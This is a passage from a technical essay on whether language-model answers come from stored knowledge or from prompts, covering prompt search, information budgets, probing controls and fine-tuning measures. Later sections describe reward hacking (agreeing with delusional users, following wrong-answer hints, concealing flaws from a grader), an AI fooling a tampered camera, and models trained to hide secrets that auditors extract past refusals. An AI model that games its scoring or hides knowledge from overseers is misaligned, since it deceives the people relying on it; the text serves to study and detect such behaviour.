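A language model is trained on text written by supporters of every political party. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a conversational model as playing a role. If the prompt introduces a helpful assistant, the model produces what such an assistant would plausibly say, and a different prompt produces a different character's words. The model starts with many characters that fit the conversation, and each new line rules some of them out.

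Shanahan and colleagues give the example of twenty questions. A person asks the model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The model answers consistently and at the end names an object that fits all its answers. But if the person regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never chosen one. The weights, like the stock of considerations, stayed the same, and they determined how likely the model was to name each object. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could avoid this by writing its choice down in hidden notes, which is possible for models that reason in text before they reply.

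On this account, a prompt that makes a model threaten someone shows that the model can play a threatening character. It does not expose what the model was really like, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" underneath. The same would apply to an optimized prompt that produces an unexpected opinion.

Shanahan and colleagues accept that models store information. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as champions, it is playing an honest person with out-of-date information, and that information is in the weights. They propose telling such errors from invention by generating the answer many times. The answers will vary widely if they are invented and hardly at all if they are based on stored information. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation but will change the story for a different listener. For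 example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knew only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knew only its age.

A test has to repeat the question under different prompts, because an optimized prompt that forces an answer will produce that answer every time.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models trained only to predict text, and they were unsure how far the account would hold after further training. More recently, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for this character inside three open models. It prompted them to play roles such as editor and jester, asked them 240 questions chosen to bring out differences in character, and computed a vector for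 each role from the models' internal values. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that such vectors differ mainly along an "Assistant Axis". The paper also finds that a model with this later training can distinguish its own writing from that of people and other models, often from a sentence or two.

So the characters are not equally available. The Assistant is the default, but not a permanent one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a user can jailbreak a model (use a prompt to get past its safety training), and that the model may then behave as though it had suddenly acquired a new character.

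### When a pattern of answers counts as a belief

If each answer depends on the prompt, a belief might still exist in the pattern that the answers make. On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to speak and act as if it were true across many situations. Nothing in the head has to correspond to the belief. Economists and decision theorists work in a similar way when they infer beliefs from choices. Suppose someone's real confidence in a claim is $p$, the person announces a confidence of $x$, and a researcher pays $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. The expected payment is

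$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2],$$

which is highest when $x = p$. Someone who wants the money does best by being honest.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that this approach can work for language models. A model cannot receive the money, and it may not have preferences for a researcher to appeal to. They also argued that models do too little besides produce text for anyone to infer stable beliefs from behaviour alone. That argument has lost some force now that models carry out long tasks with tools. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal values in a way that they cannot with a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, and they set four standards for calling it a belief:

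- Accuracy: the state should usually be right about things the model ought to know. Being right is not enough, because other properties, such as being easy to check online, can coincide with truth in a set of test sentences.
- Coherence: it should survive rewording and simple logic. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
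- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and people. There is some evidence against this, since the internal direction that separates true from false seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.
- Use: the model should rely on it. If researchers alter the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, the model should start giving worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

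Each standard is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no state that meets the standards well enough. In the model that sends a traveller to Ravenna, the link between Dante and Florence may be accurate, but it fails the standard of use.

The standards are harder to apply to values. Herrmann and Levinstein test accuracy only on settled facts and leave out claims such as "humans have free will", because there is no agreed answer to compare with the model's. Values can therefore be tested only for coherence, uniformity and use. An opinion that appears under one optimized prompt and disappears when someone rewords the prompt would fail on coherence, even if the prompt scored well in the search.

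### Models that hardly ever change their answer

The idea that models form answers on the spot explains why a model can argue both sides of a contested question with equal confidence. It is less convincing when nearly every wording gets the same answer. If a model says "Paris" each time someone asks for the capital of France, something seems to have been fixed beforehand. Calderon and colleagues' results also suggest this, since rewording factual questions hardly changed recent models' overall scores.

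One reply is that someone with nine considerations for a tax and one against will support it consistently without having a stored verdict. Zaller and Feldman allow for such people and think many political activists are among them. The work on personas suggests a similar reply for models. If almost every ordinary prompt elicits the Assistant persona, the model's answers will be steady because the persona is steady, and they may change when a prompt displaces it.

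This reply makes the view hard to test with ordinary questions, because a set of considerations that mostly favours one side produces the same answers as a stored verdict. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the considerations while keeping the question the same. If a model favours an inheritance tax because it associates the tax with fairness, weakening that association inside the model should weaken its support, whereas a stored verdict would stay the same.

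For simple facts, the reply is too large a concession. If everything in the weights that bears on the capital of France points to Paris, the weights store that fact, and forming the answer when asked is the same as retrieving it. Role-play does not change this. A prompt that casts a model as a flat-earther changes its answer about the Earth's shape, but in a new conversation the same weights again produce the answer that the Earth is round.

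## How much of an answer a prompt can carry, and how to test it

Counting a model's correct answers can help show whether they came from the weights or from the prompt. A short prompt can hold only a limited amount of information, so if the model answers enough unrelated questions correctly, most of those answers can't have come from the prompt.

### A budget in bits

Information theory measures information in bits. It takes one bit to settle a choice between two equally likely options, and $\log_2 N$ bits to settle a choice among $N$. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^k$ different prompts of $k$ tokens, so picking one of them conveys at most

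$$\log_2 V^k = k \log_2 V$$

bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token is worth at most 15.6 bits, and ten tokens are worth at most 156.

A yes/no belief takes one bit to specify, so a prompt can easily supply it. But if a thousand unrelated facts each have 32 equally likely answers, it takes five bits to specify one answer and 5,000 to specify them all. A model that always picks its most probable token gives the same answers whenever it receives the same prompt, so ten-token prompts can produce at most $2^{156}$ of the $2^{5000}$ possible sets of answers.

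| What the prompt has to supply | Bits | Fewest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 | 1 |
| One answer out of 32 | 5 | 1 |
| A choice among 1,000 stored skills | 10 | 1 |
| 50 unrelated yes/no answers | 50 | 4 |
| 1,000 unrelated yes/no answers | 1,000 | 65 |
| 1,000 unrelated answers out of 32 | 5,000 | 321 |

The budget limits partial success too. Imagine a model that has stored none of the thousand facts and guesses at random, with fresh guesses for every prompt. An average prompt would get about 3 per cent right. If a search could somehow try every ten-token prompt on all thousand facts, the best score $q$ would be roughly the solution of

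$$q \log_2 \frac{q}{1/32} + (1-q) \log_2 \frac{1-q}{31/32} = \frac{156}{1000},$$

which is 14 per cent. The left side is the number of bits per fact that it takes to be right that often by selection alone. Real searches try far fewer prompts. Picking the best of 1,000 ready-made candidates adds at most ten bits, which is just enough to pay for the 17 out of 20 in the coin-tossing example, a score with a probability of about 1 in 780, or 9.6 bits. A search can add more if it writes new candidates after seeing the right answers, as most do.

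These figures apply to facts that the search used. If the search didn't use the answers to the held-out facts, and those answers really are unrelated to the ones it did use, then even an extremely long prompt contains no information about them. The budget is most useful when a researcher can't be sure of that, or has to search and test on the same facts. It also shows the danger of searching for a separate prompt for each fact, as Yin and colleagues did, because a whole prompt is then available to encode each five-bit answer.

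The calculation has two qualifications. First, it assumes that the thousand answers are unrelated. If 550 of a thousand musicians play jazz, one token that makes the model always answer "jazz" gets 550 right, which is how Zhong and colleagues got an untrained network to score 55 per cent on musical genres. How much a prompt has to carry depends on the length of the shortest rule that generates the answers, so a short rule can fit in a prompt however many facts it covers.

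Second, a few bits can select something much larger. The instruction "Translate into French" takes a handful of tokens, but the vocabulary and grammar needed to follow it would fill several books. The prompt can't have contained them, so it must have elicited a skill already in the weights. Similarly, a prompt that casts the model as a socialist changes its answers to hundreds of political questions. The weights must contain a detailed picture of what socialists think, but the prompt supplied the few bits needed to choose a socialist.

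Because a prompt can carry only so much information, we can rule out the view that it supplied the answers if they are many and varied. We can't rule that out for a single opinion, and this limit doesn't help us tell whether the model had already stored a verdict or formed it when asked.

### Which answers a short prompt can reach

A prompt long enough to encode an answer may still fail to make the model produce it. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how often short prompts succeed. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target next token for each, and searched for a prompt that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most probable next token. For prompts of four or more tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient, a descendant of AutoPrompt that also uses gradients to help choose token swaps.

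When the target was the token that came next in Wikipedia, prompts of up to ten tokens made it the model's most likely next token over 97 per cent of the time on all three models tested. The models would presumably have predicted many of those tokens unaided, so the figure overstates what the prompts contributed. Two other tests are more informative. When the targets were the 75 tokens the model considered most likely, the search found working prompts for at least 85 per cent of them. When Bhargava and colleagues drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens, it found them for 46 per cent on Falcon-7b, a model with 7 billion weights. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. Among the targets for which the search succeeded, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to how long the prompt had to be.

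That result is a problem for anyone who treats a successful search as proof that the model "really" favoured an answer. But it concerns single tokens, with a new prompt for each target, so each prompt has to carry very little information. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so specifying one takes exactly 16 bits, the most that a single prompt token can carry. Ten tokens can carry ten times as much, yet the search found no working prompt for more than half of the uniformly sampled targets. Either the search was too weak to find the right prompts or the model can't use most of that capacity.

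Some theory supports the second explanation. Attention layers combine information from different tokens. Bhargava and colleagues proved that if the existing text pushes a layer's output far enough away from a target, $k$ added tokens can't cancel the push, because the most they can cancel grows only in proportion to $k$. The proof covers a single layer, not a full model, which has dozens.

### Compressing stored text

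The same kind of search becomes much better evidence when the target is long. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use it to test whether a model has memorized a passage. They look for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model reproduce a passage $y$ exactly, and compare the two lengths in tokens:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}.$$

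They count a passage as memorized if this "adversarial compression ratio" is above 1, meaning the model produced more tokens than it received. Their search starts with a prompt of five random tokens and optimizes it with greedy coordinate gradient for up to 200 steps. If the model reproduces the passage, they repeat the search with one token fewer. If it doesn't, they add five tokens and allow more steps.

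In one example, the chat version of Llama 2 was given the request "Give me a famous quote" with two optimized tokens, "Iron" and "imper", and replied with a 16-word quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". The second token is plainly a hint, since it is the start of the first word. But two tokens from Llama's vocabulary of about 30,000 carry at most 30 bits, too few to encode the other fifteen words, so the prompt must have selected a quotation already stored in the model's weights. Another pair of search results shows that a model can refuse to give a quotation it has memorized. When Schwarzschild and colleagues told the model to abstain from giving famous quotes, it declined an ordinary request, but a short optimized prompt still produced the same quotation.

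Their threshold of 1 is too low for counting alone to prove that a model has stored a passage. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable, so it contains much less information per token than an arbitrary string. If a model gives each token of a passage a probability of one in eight, the passage needs only three bits per token. Ten optimized tokens could then, in principle, specify about 50 tokens of prose the model had never encountered, a ratio of 5. In practice, searches seem to fall far short of this. Passages posted online after the models' training ended had low ratios, which supports the threshold as a working rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues also suggest comparing the ratio with that achieved by an ordinary compression program or by another language model that has never seen the text.

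The test fails on text that follows a rule. "Count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt that produces a very long output, but nobody would infer that the model had memorized the list. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because they were interested in copyright. The example is still informative about what a model contains, since the output shows that the model has stored the ability to count.

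### Soft prompts and natural sentences

Soft prompts are made of vectors instead of tokens from a vocabulary, so their maximum capacity is the number of bits used to store them. The five vectors that Lester and colleagues describe contain 20,480 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold about 330,000 bits, or 65 times what the thousand facts require. A model can't use all of that capacity, because small changes to the vectors hardly affect its output.

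Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, turn this observation into a proof. They divide the space of possible prompts into regions so small that all the prompts in a region produce nearly the same outputs. The number of regions takes the place of $V^k$ in the argument for tokens, so the number of question-answer pairs that a prompt can make a transformer (the standard design for language models) reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. They also prove that no prompt, however long, can exceed a certain ceiling. Both limits depend on how much a change in the input can change the model's output. That sensitivity can be enormous in a deep network, so the theorems establish that a limit exists but don't give a useful figure for a model like BERT. Researchers therefore have to measure the capacity of soft prompts by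 experiment.

At the other extreme, a prompt in natural English carries much less than $k \log_2 V$ bits, since most strings of tokens aren't English. A language model can estimate how much less. If it gives a prompt $p$ the probability $P(p)$, the prompt carries $-\log_2 P(p)$ bits. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, build on a standard bound that links this quantity to performance on new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

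$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln (m/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\hat{R}(p)$ is the prompt's error rate on the $m$ examples used in the search and $R(p)$ is its error rate on new ones. The more surprising the prompt, the more room there was for the search to fit accidents of its examples.

Madras and colleagues used a related bound in a search for prompts that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech. When they searched for accuracy alone, they got a 120-bit question about hatred or prejudice towards groups, which lists several characteristics and includes an intent to cause harm. It misclassified 8.7 per cent of the training examples and 14.1 per cent of new ones. When they also penalized unlikely prompts, they got "Is this hate speech?", which carries about 25 bits and misclassified 13.1 per cent of the training examples and 11.2 per cent of new ones. This is one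 small task, and the guarantees were weak. The bound guaranteed only that the short prompt's error rate was below 47 per cent, and it guaranteed nothing for the long one. Still, the comparison gives a reason to trust a plain question more than a strange one with a better training score. Plain wording isn't always safe, though, since "a true Florentine" is also natural English.

In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove that if a set of tasks needs more information than the user's prompt carries, the model can't tell some of the tasks apart, and improving the model won't remove the resulting errors. In their example, a patient's pain can take any value between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. The best any model can do is guess the middle of the reported band. By the same logic, if a model reliably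 gives details that neither the prompt nor the question contained, and that follow no simple rule, the details must have come from knowledge stored in the weights.

### Counting the bits in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raises the same problem as prompt search. When training on a few examples makes a model better at a task, the training may have brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the two by measuring how much information the model had to absorb.

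Their measure starts with the model's surprise at each training example. Before the model trains on example $i$, it predicts the label $y_i$ from the input $x_i$. If it gave the right label probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. Adding up these losses over $n$ examples gives the description length,

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after the first $i-1$ examples. It is the number of bits that one person would need to send the labels to another who had the inputs, a copy of the model and the same training procedure. Some of those bits reflect uncertainty that training never removes. To take them out, Donoway and colleagues subtract the final model's average loss on test data, $L_{\text{test}}$, once for each example:

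$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n L_{\text{test}}.$$

The result, excess description length, estimates how much the model absorbed from the examples that also helps with new ones.

In a small numerical example, three models answer 100 yes/no questions. They all start by guessing, so their loss is one bit per label. The first model identifies the task after four examples, and its loss then drops to 0.1 bits per label. The second needs 60 examples to do the same. The third gets random labels, so its loss stays at one bit.

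| | Loss on training labels | MDL | Final test loss × 100 | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill already stored | 4 at 1 bit, 96 at 0.1 | 13.6 | 10 | 3.6 bits |
| Skill taught | 60 at 1 bit, 40 at 0.1 | 64 | 10 | 54 bits |
| Random labels | 100 at 1 bit | 100 | 100 | 0 bits |

The first two models end up performing equally well, but one absorbed 15 times as much information to get there. Absorbing little information indicates elicitation only if performance also improved a lot. The third model absorbed none because there was nothing to learn.

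One of Donoway and colleagues' toy models shows how a single example can be enough. A learner considers $m$ equally likely rules and sees one example that fits only one of them. Its uncertainty about the rule falls from $\log_2 m$ bits to zero. They illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can already give all three replies needs one example to identify which kind the user wants.

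Donoway and colleagues add that even a yes/no label can provide many bits about the rule. This is true of a single unlikely label, but not of the average. Suppose there are 16 equally likely rules, and only one predicts "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" label has a probability of 1/16, so it conveys four bits and identifies the rule. But 15 times out of 16 the label is "no", which conveys very little, so the average is about a third of a bit. Donoway and colleagues are wrong to write that the average information a label gives about the rule, its mutual information, can exceed the label's own entropy. The toy model still holds, because one well-chosen example can single out a stored skill.

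Donoway and colleagues' experiments on Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights fit the general picture. When a model already had a skill, the information it absorbed per example fell steadily as the training set grew. When the skill was new, the information per example rose at first. They also limited how many weights could change. Performance began to fall below that of full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for skills the model already had, and above 1 bit for new ones. Teaching a model a related skill first, such as multiplication, cut the information the later task required by a factor of 10 to 100. They warn that early training often teaches only the format of the answer, so researchers should score the answer without the words around it.

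*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (individual weights) recovered up to half of the performance gap between a model before and after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95 per cent took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, ten of them can hold 160 bits, about the same as ten prompt tokens. So few numbers seem unlikely to contain half of a complicated skill, which suggests that most of it was probably in the model already.

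These results all concern fine-tuning, so extending them to prompts is an inference. The comparison seems reasonable, since a short prompt and a few adjustable weights both leave nearly all of the model unchanged. But weights and prompts affect a model differently, and we have no reason to expect the same thresholds in bits. Excess description length also measures prediction rather than knowledge, and it changes with the training method. To use it for prompt search, a researcher would have to recalibrate it on skills the model is known to have or lack.

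### Untrained networks and arbitrary answers

For many searches, theory gives only loose limits on how much of an answer the prompt can carry, so researchers also need experiments that show what a particular search can supply. Zhong and colleagues ran one such experiment as a control, searching for prompts on a network with random weights. But a search that fails on an untrained network can still supply answers to a trained one, because the trained network may be much easier to steer.

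A second control comes from work on probes like the one Gekhman and colleagues trained. A probe that identifies nouns and verbs may have found that information in the model, or it may have learned the task from its own training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures the second possibility by giving each word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

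They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. A simple linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A more flexible probe got 97.3 per cent of the real labels right but also 92.8 per cent of the random ones, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) applied both controls to learned prompts. They trained a prefix of up to 200 vectors to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, label parts of speech. The table gives the percentage of labels GPT-2 got right.

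| | Real labels | Random label for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | 94.3 | 74.5 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Always giving the commonest label | 12.6 | 6.6 |

With the untrained network, the prefix barely beat always guessing the most common label, which suggests that it supplied almost nothing. But the random-label result shows that it supplied a great deal to GPT-2, which can't have stored labels that the researchers had just made up. Li and colleagues were surprised by this result and concluded, surely correctly, that random-label accuracy depends on the model as well as on the probe. A trained network represents each word distinctly, so a prefix can attach labels to words, whereas an untrained network's representations are mostly noise. The top right figure matters most for deciding where an answer came from, because it means that a random-weights control can badly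 underestimate how much a soft prompt carries into a working model. A prefix of 200 vectors is unusually large, though, and a prompt of a few words could carry far less.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes random labels as too artificial. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but Hewitt and Liang's control gives it the same label in every sentence. The ideal system for such a task memorizes a list, so performance on it is weak evidence of how a probe would handle real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help. Donoway and colleagues later built on this approach.

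Researchers can also design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict which steps in a model's reasoning will help it reach an answer. Early steps help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a step's position. One control shuffles the labels only among steps at the same position. For a search about musicians, the equivalent would be to shuffle genres among the musicians, which keeps jazz as common as before but breaks any link between a genre and a name.

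All this is necessary because prompt search usually has access to the right answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for bringing out a model's abilities without labelled answers, and tests it on a preference the model could not have known about, which is that the better of two poems is the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing. A prompt search with labelled pairs could probably find "choose the poem about the sun" quite quickly, but its success would show only that the labels had revealed the preference.

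### Searching for the opposite answer

An opposite-target control is a second search, with equal effort, for a prompt that makes the same model give the contrary answer. Both searches must use the same number of candidates, length limit, starting prompts and model for proposing revisions. The researcher then tests the best prompt from each search on held-out wordings of the question.

If a search for "agree" and a search for "disagree" both reach 95 per cent, neither result says which way the model leaned. An uneven outcome is more interesting. Say that one search gets the model to agree 95 per cent of the time and the other gets it to disagree only 60 per cent of the time. To estimate the lean, write $b$ for the model's initial log odds of agreeing (the logarithm of the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of disagreeing), and assume that both searches can shift the log odds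 by the same amount $s$. Then

$$b + s = \ln \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94, \qquad -b + s = \ln \frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.41,$$

so $b$ is about 1.27, which corresponds to agreeing 78 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent that the first search would have reported on its own is mostly pressure from the prompt.

The weak point is the assumption that the two shifts are equal. Models, like people, may agree more readily than they disagree, whatever the topic. Reversing the statement, so that agreeing means the opposite, would reveal this tendency. Safety training can also make one answer hard to elicit even if the model has no view. A lean of 78 per cent could come from a stored opinion or from a mixture of considerations, and the control can't distinguish between them.

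For factual questions, the control is most useful for comparing search methods. When Yin and colleagues searched for false answers, AutoPrompt found most of them and the meaning-preserving search found very few. A right answer found by AutoPrompt is therefore much weaker evidence that the model had stored it than one found by the meaning-preserving search. But Batorski and colleagues' wrong-answer prompts showed that a successful search for a wrong answer doesn't mean the model lacks the right one.

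### New facts and new wordings

The easiest test is to try the prompt on facts that weren't used to find it. If a prompt found on one set of birthplaces also works on a thousand others, with varied answers that the first set doesn't predict, the answers came from the weights, because the prompt can't carry that much information. The test fails when the two sets share a pattern, and splitting a dataset at random gives both sets the same patterns. A better split would put different answers in each set, so that the search uses people born in Salzburg and Warsaw and the test uses people born in Florence and Pisa. A prompt that merely favours common answers from the search set would do worse on this split than on a random one. Names would still provide clues, since an Italian surname makes an Italian city a good guess.

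For a single opinion or fact, a researcher can hold out only the wording of the question. They can keep the optimized prompt, paraphrase the question and see whether the answer stays the same. This exposes prompts that depend on one exact string of tokens, and for beliefs it is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence. It doesn't expose prompts that hint at the answer, because a hint such as "As a true Florentine" will make a model say "Florence" however the researcher asks about Dante's birthplace.

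Failure is also hard to interpret, because some of AutoPrompt's fragile prompts may have been eliciting stored facts. It helps to ask the question in a few ordinary wordings without the optimized prompt. If the answer still appears, the model had it stored. If it appears only with the optimized prompt, the researcher still needs one of the other tests.

### Reading the prompt

When a prompt is in plain language, someone can simply read it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested how much this reveals about reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the intended task. They compared GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues' plain-language prompt search, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn higher scores. Both methods worked on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, in three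 settings with deliberate flaws:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as an answer field in the question's metadata. The scoring rewarded the model for following the hint.
- Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, for example that new streetlights were watching them. The scoring rewarded agreement if the user's history suggested trust in AI, and sensible replies if it suggested scepticism.
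- The model had to link two words through common phrases, as in "deep", "down", "nowhere", and then list possible flaws in its own answer. The grader read the list, so admitting flaws lowered the score.

For each response that exploited a flaw, another model judged whether the optimized prompt stated the strategy. With reinforcement learning there was no such prompt, so the judge read the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The judges, which also decided what counted as hacking, agreed with human annotators on 88 per cent of a sample of labels. In all three settings, among models that hacked often, the prompts stated the strategy more consistently than the chains of thought did. The prompts also described it in detail, while the chains of thought tended to mention it in passing.

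The comparison favoured prompts in two ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks simple enough to carry out without reasoning, so the trained models had little need to write them down. In most of the GEPA runs, they also explicitly instructed the model writing the prompts to look for hacks, because it otherwise seemed to avoid suggesting them. An additional test suggests that prompts keep their advantage without this instruction, but Biddulph and Carroll don't expect that advantage to extend to complicated hacks, where a chain of thought usually reveals the strategy too.

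Reading a prompt works better when combined with deleting parts of it. Biddulph and Carroll told a model which hack to look for and had it remove the sentences that described it. Hacking fell and performance on the intended task rose, which is good evidence that those sentences had induced the hacking. In a separate procedure, they removed instructions that made no difference to the score, which often left a much shorter prompt to inspect. In rare cases, a prompt still caused hacking indirectly, without describing it.

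A readable prompt also leaves out what the model already does unprompted. In an early version of the word task, the request for self-criticism was less forceful, and the model rarely criticized itself under any prompt. There was no reason for the optimized prompts to mention the hack, although the model was hacking all the time. An optimized prompt is therefore best read as a list of what the search had to add to get a high score. A prompt that contains the answer probably induced it. If the answer isn't in the prompt and no indirect hint explains the result, it has to come from the weights.

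## Searching for knowledge a model does not report

Most methods for telling whether an answer came from the weights or the prompt need an answer key, if only to score the search. But people would most like to search a model for things they don't know themselves, where the key may be missing or wrong.

### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, called this problem eliciting latent knowledge in a report of the same name (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report illustrates it with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs it. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show for each, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. One sequence might keep a thief out, while another might end with the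 diamond gone and a tampered camera still showing it on its pedestal. People would rate the two videos equally, but the AI must in some sense have taken account of the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show.

The obvious remedy is to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues imagine training an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer such questions, using scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. The reporter might become what they call a direct translator, which puts the model's own picture of events into words, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers on every scene that people label correctly, so training on those scenes doesn't clearly favour the direct translator. If people mislabel some scenes, training favours the human simulator,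 because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating is the most natural way for a model to answer, so training might not produce a human simulator. But the possibility that it could still counts against this method, because they want one that works even in the worst case. Researchers are still proposing alternatives. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under overseers of varying quality, in the hope that it can later answer as it would for an ideal overseer.

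### When the labels are wrong

A prompt search scored on people's labels has the same fault. Suppose a language model receives the records of 200 nights at the vault, and guards have labelled each night by watching the video. On 20 of them, a thief tampered with the camera and took the diamond, and the guards wrongly recorded that it was there. Assume for simplicity that the model can always determine what happened and predict what the guards will say. The search compares two prompts.

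| | Nights | Guards' label | "Is the diamond there?" | "Would the guards say the diamond is there?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 140 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft visible on camera | 40 | No | No | No |
| Theft with a tampered camera | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreement with the labels | | | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement with the truth | | | 100% | 90% |

The search keeps the question about the guards and discards the direct question, which would have exposed all 60 thefts. Held-out data won't reveal the mistake if the same guards labelled it. A real search wouldn't have to write anything so blatant. "Base your answer on what the video shows" sounds like good advice, but it could have the same effect.

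Leaving out the nights on which the guards might be wrong doesn't solve the problem. Both prompts score 100 per cent on the other 180 nights, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the model is sometimes mistaken about events, the direct question may score lower than the other prompt, because the remaining nights are the ones that guards find easy.

Researchers could add cases that fool the guards but whose outcome they know, such as thefts they staged. With 20 of these added to the 180 clean nights, the direct question would score 100 per cent and the question about the guards 90 per cent. That would settle the choice between the two questions here, provided that the model handles staged and real tampering in the same way.

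### Models trained to keep a secret

To compare methods for finding hidden knowledge, researchers use test models with a known secret. They train a model to have a hidden fact, skill or tendency, and then score attempts to find it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds:

- Secret word: the model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in its training data either.
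- Hidden instruction: the user's question comes with a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text. The model follows the instruction, for example by replying in the style of a telegram, but refuses to reveal it.
- User's gender: the model gives advice that fits a woman, or in another version a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. Asked how much iron the user needs, the first version gives the figure for women.

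After checking that the models used their secrets, Cywiński and colleagues told a smaller model, the auditor, what kind of secret each one had and had it guess the secret. The auditor got one guess at the word, five at the instruction and a choice of two for the gender. The table gives its scores after the secret-keeping model was directly told to reveal its secret. The scores are the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender, and how close the best guess came in meaning for the instruction.

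| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demand and the reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The model's continuation of a reply begun for it | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| A message the model wrote as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| A reply after many examples of secrets given away | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Best method based on internal values | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |

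The two most successful methods put the model in an unusual position, either continuing a reply already begun for it or writing the user's next message. Cywiński and colleagues tuned details such as the opening words on separate validation data, so the tuning was a small prompt search.

Demanding the secret word did not work well, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that one English word, though asking for it in another language helped. Playing the game normally worked far better than any demand. When the auditor saw a hint instead of a refusal, it guessed the word 42 per cent of the time, and information from the model's internal values raised that to 85 per cent.

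The gender result is strong evidence that the answer came from the weights, because the score averages over models trained on female and on male users. A prompt that pushed every model towards "female" would produce the right answer only for the models trained on female users, for an average of 50 per cent. The hidden instruction, by contrast, is in the prompt all along, and the original Llama model could already decode some Base64, so the successful methods mainly had to get past the refusal.

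### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

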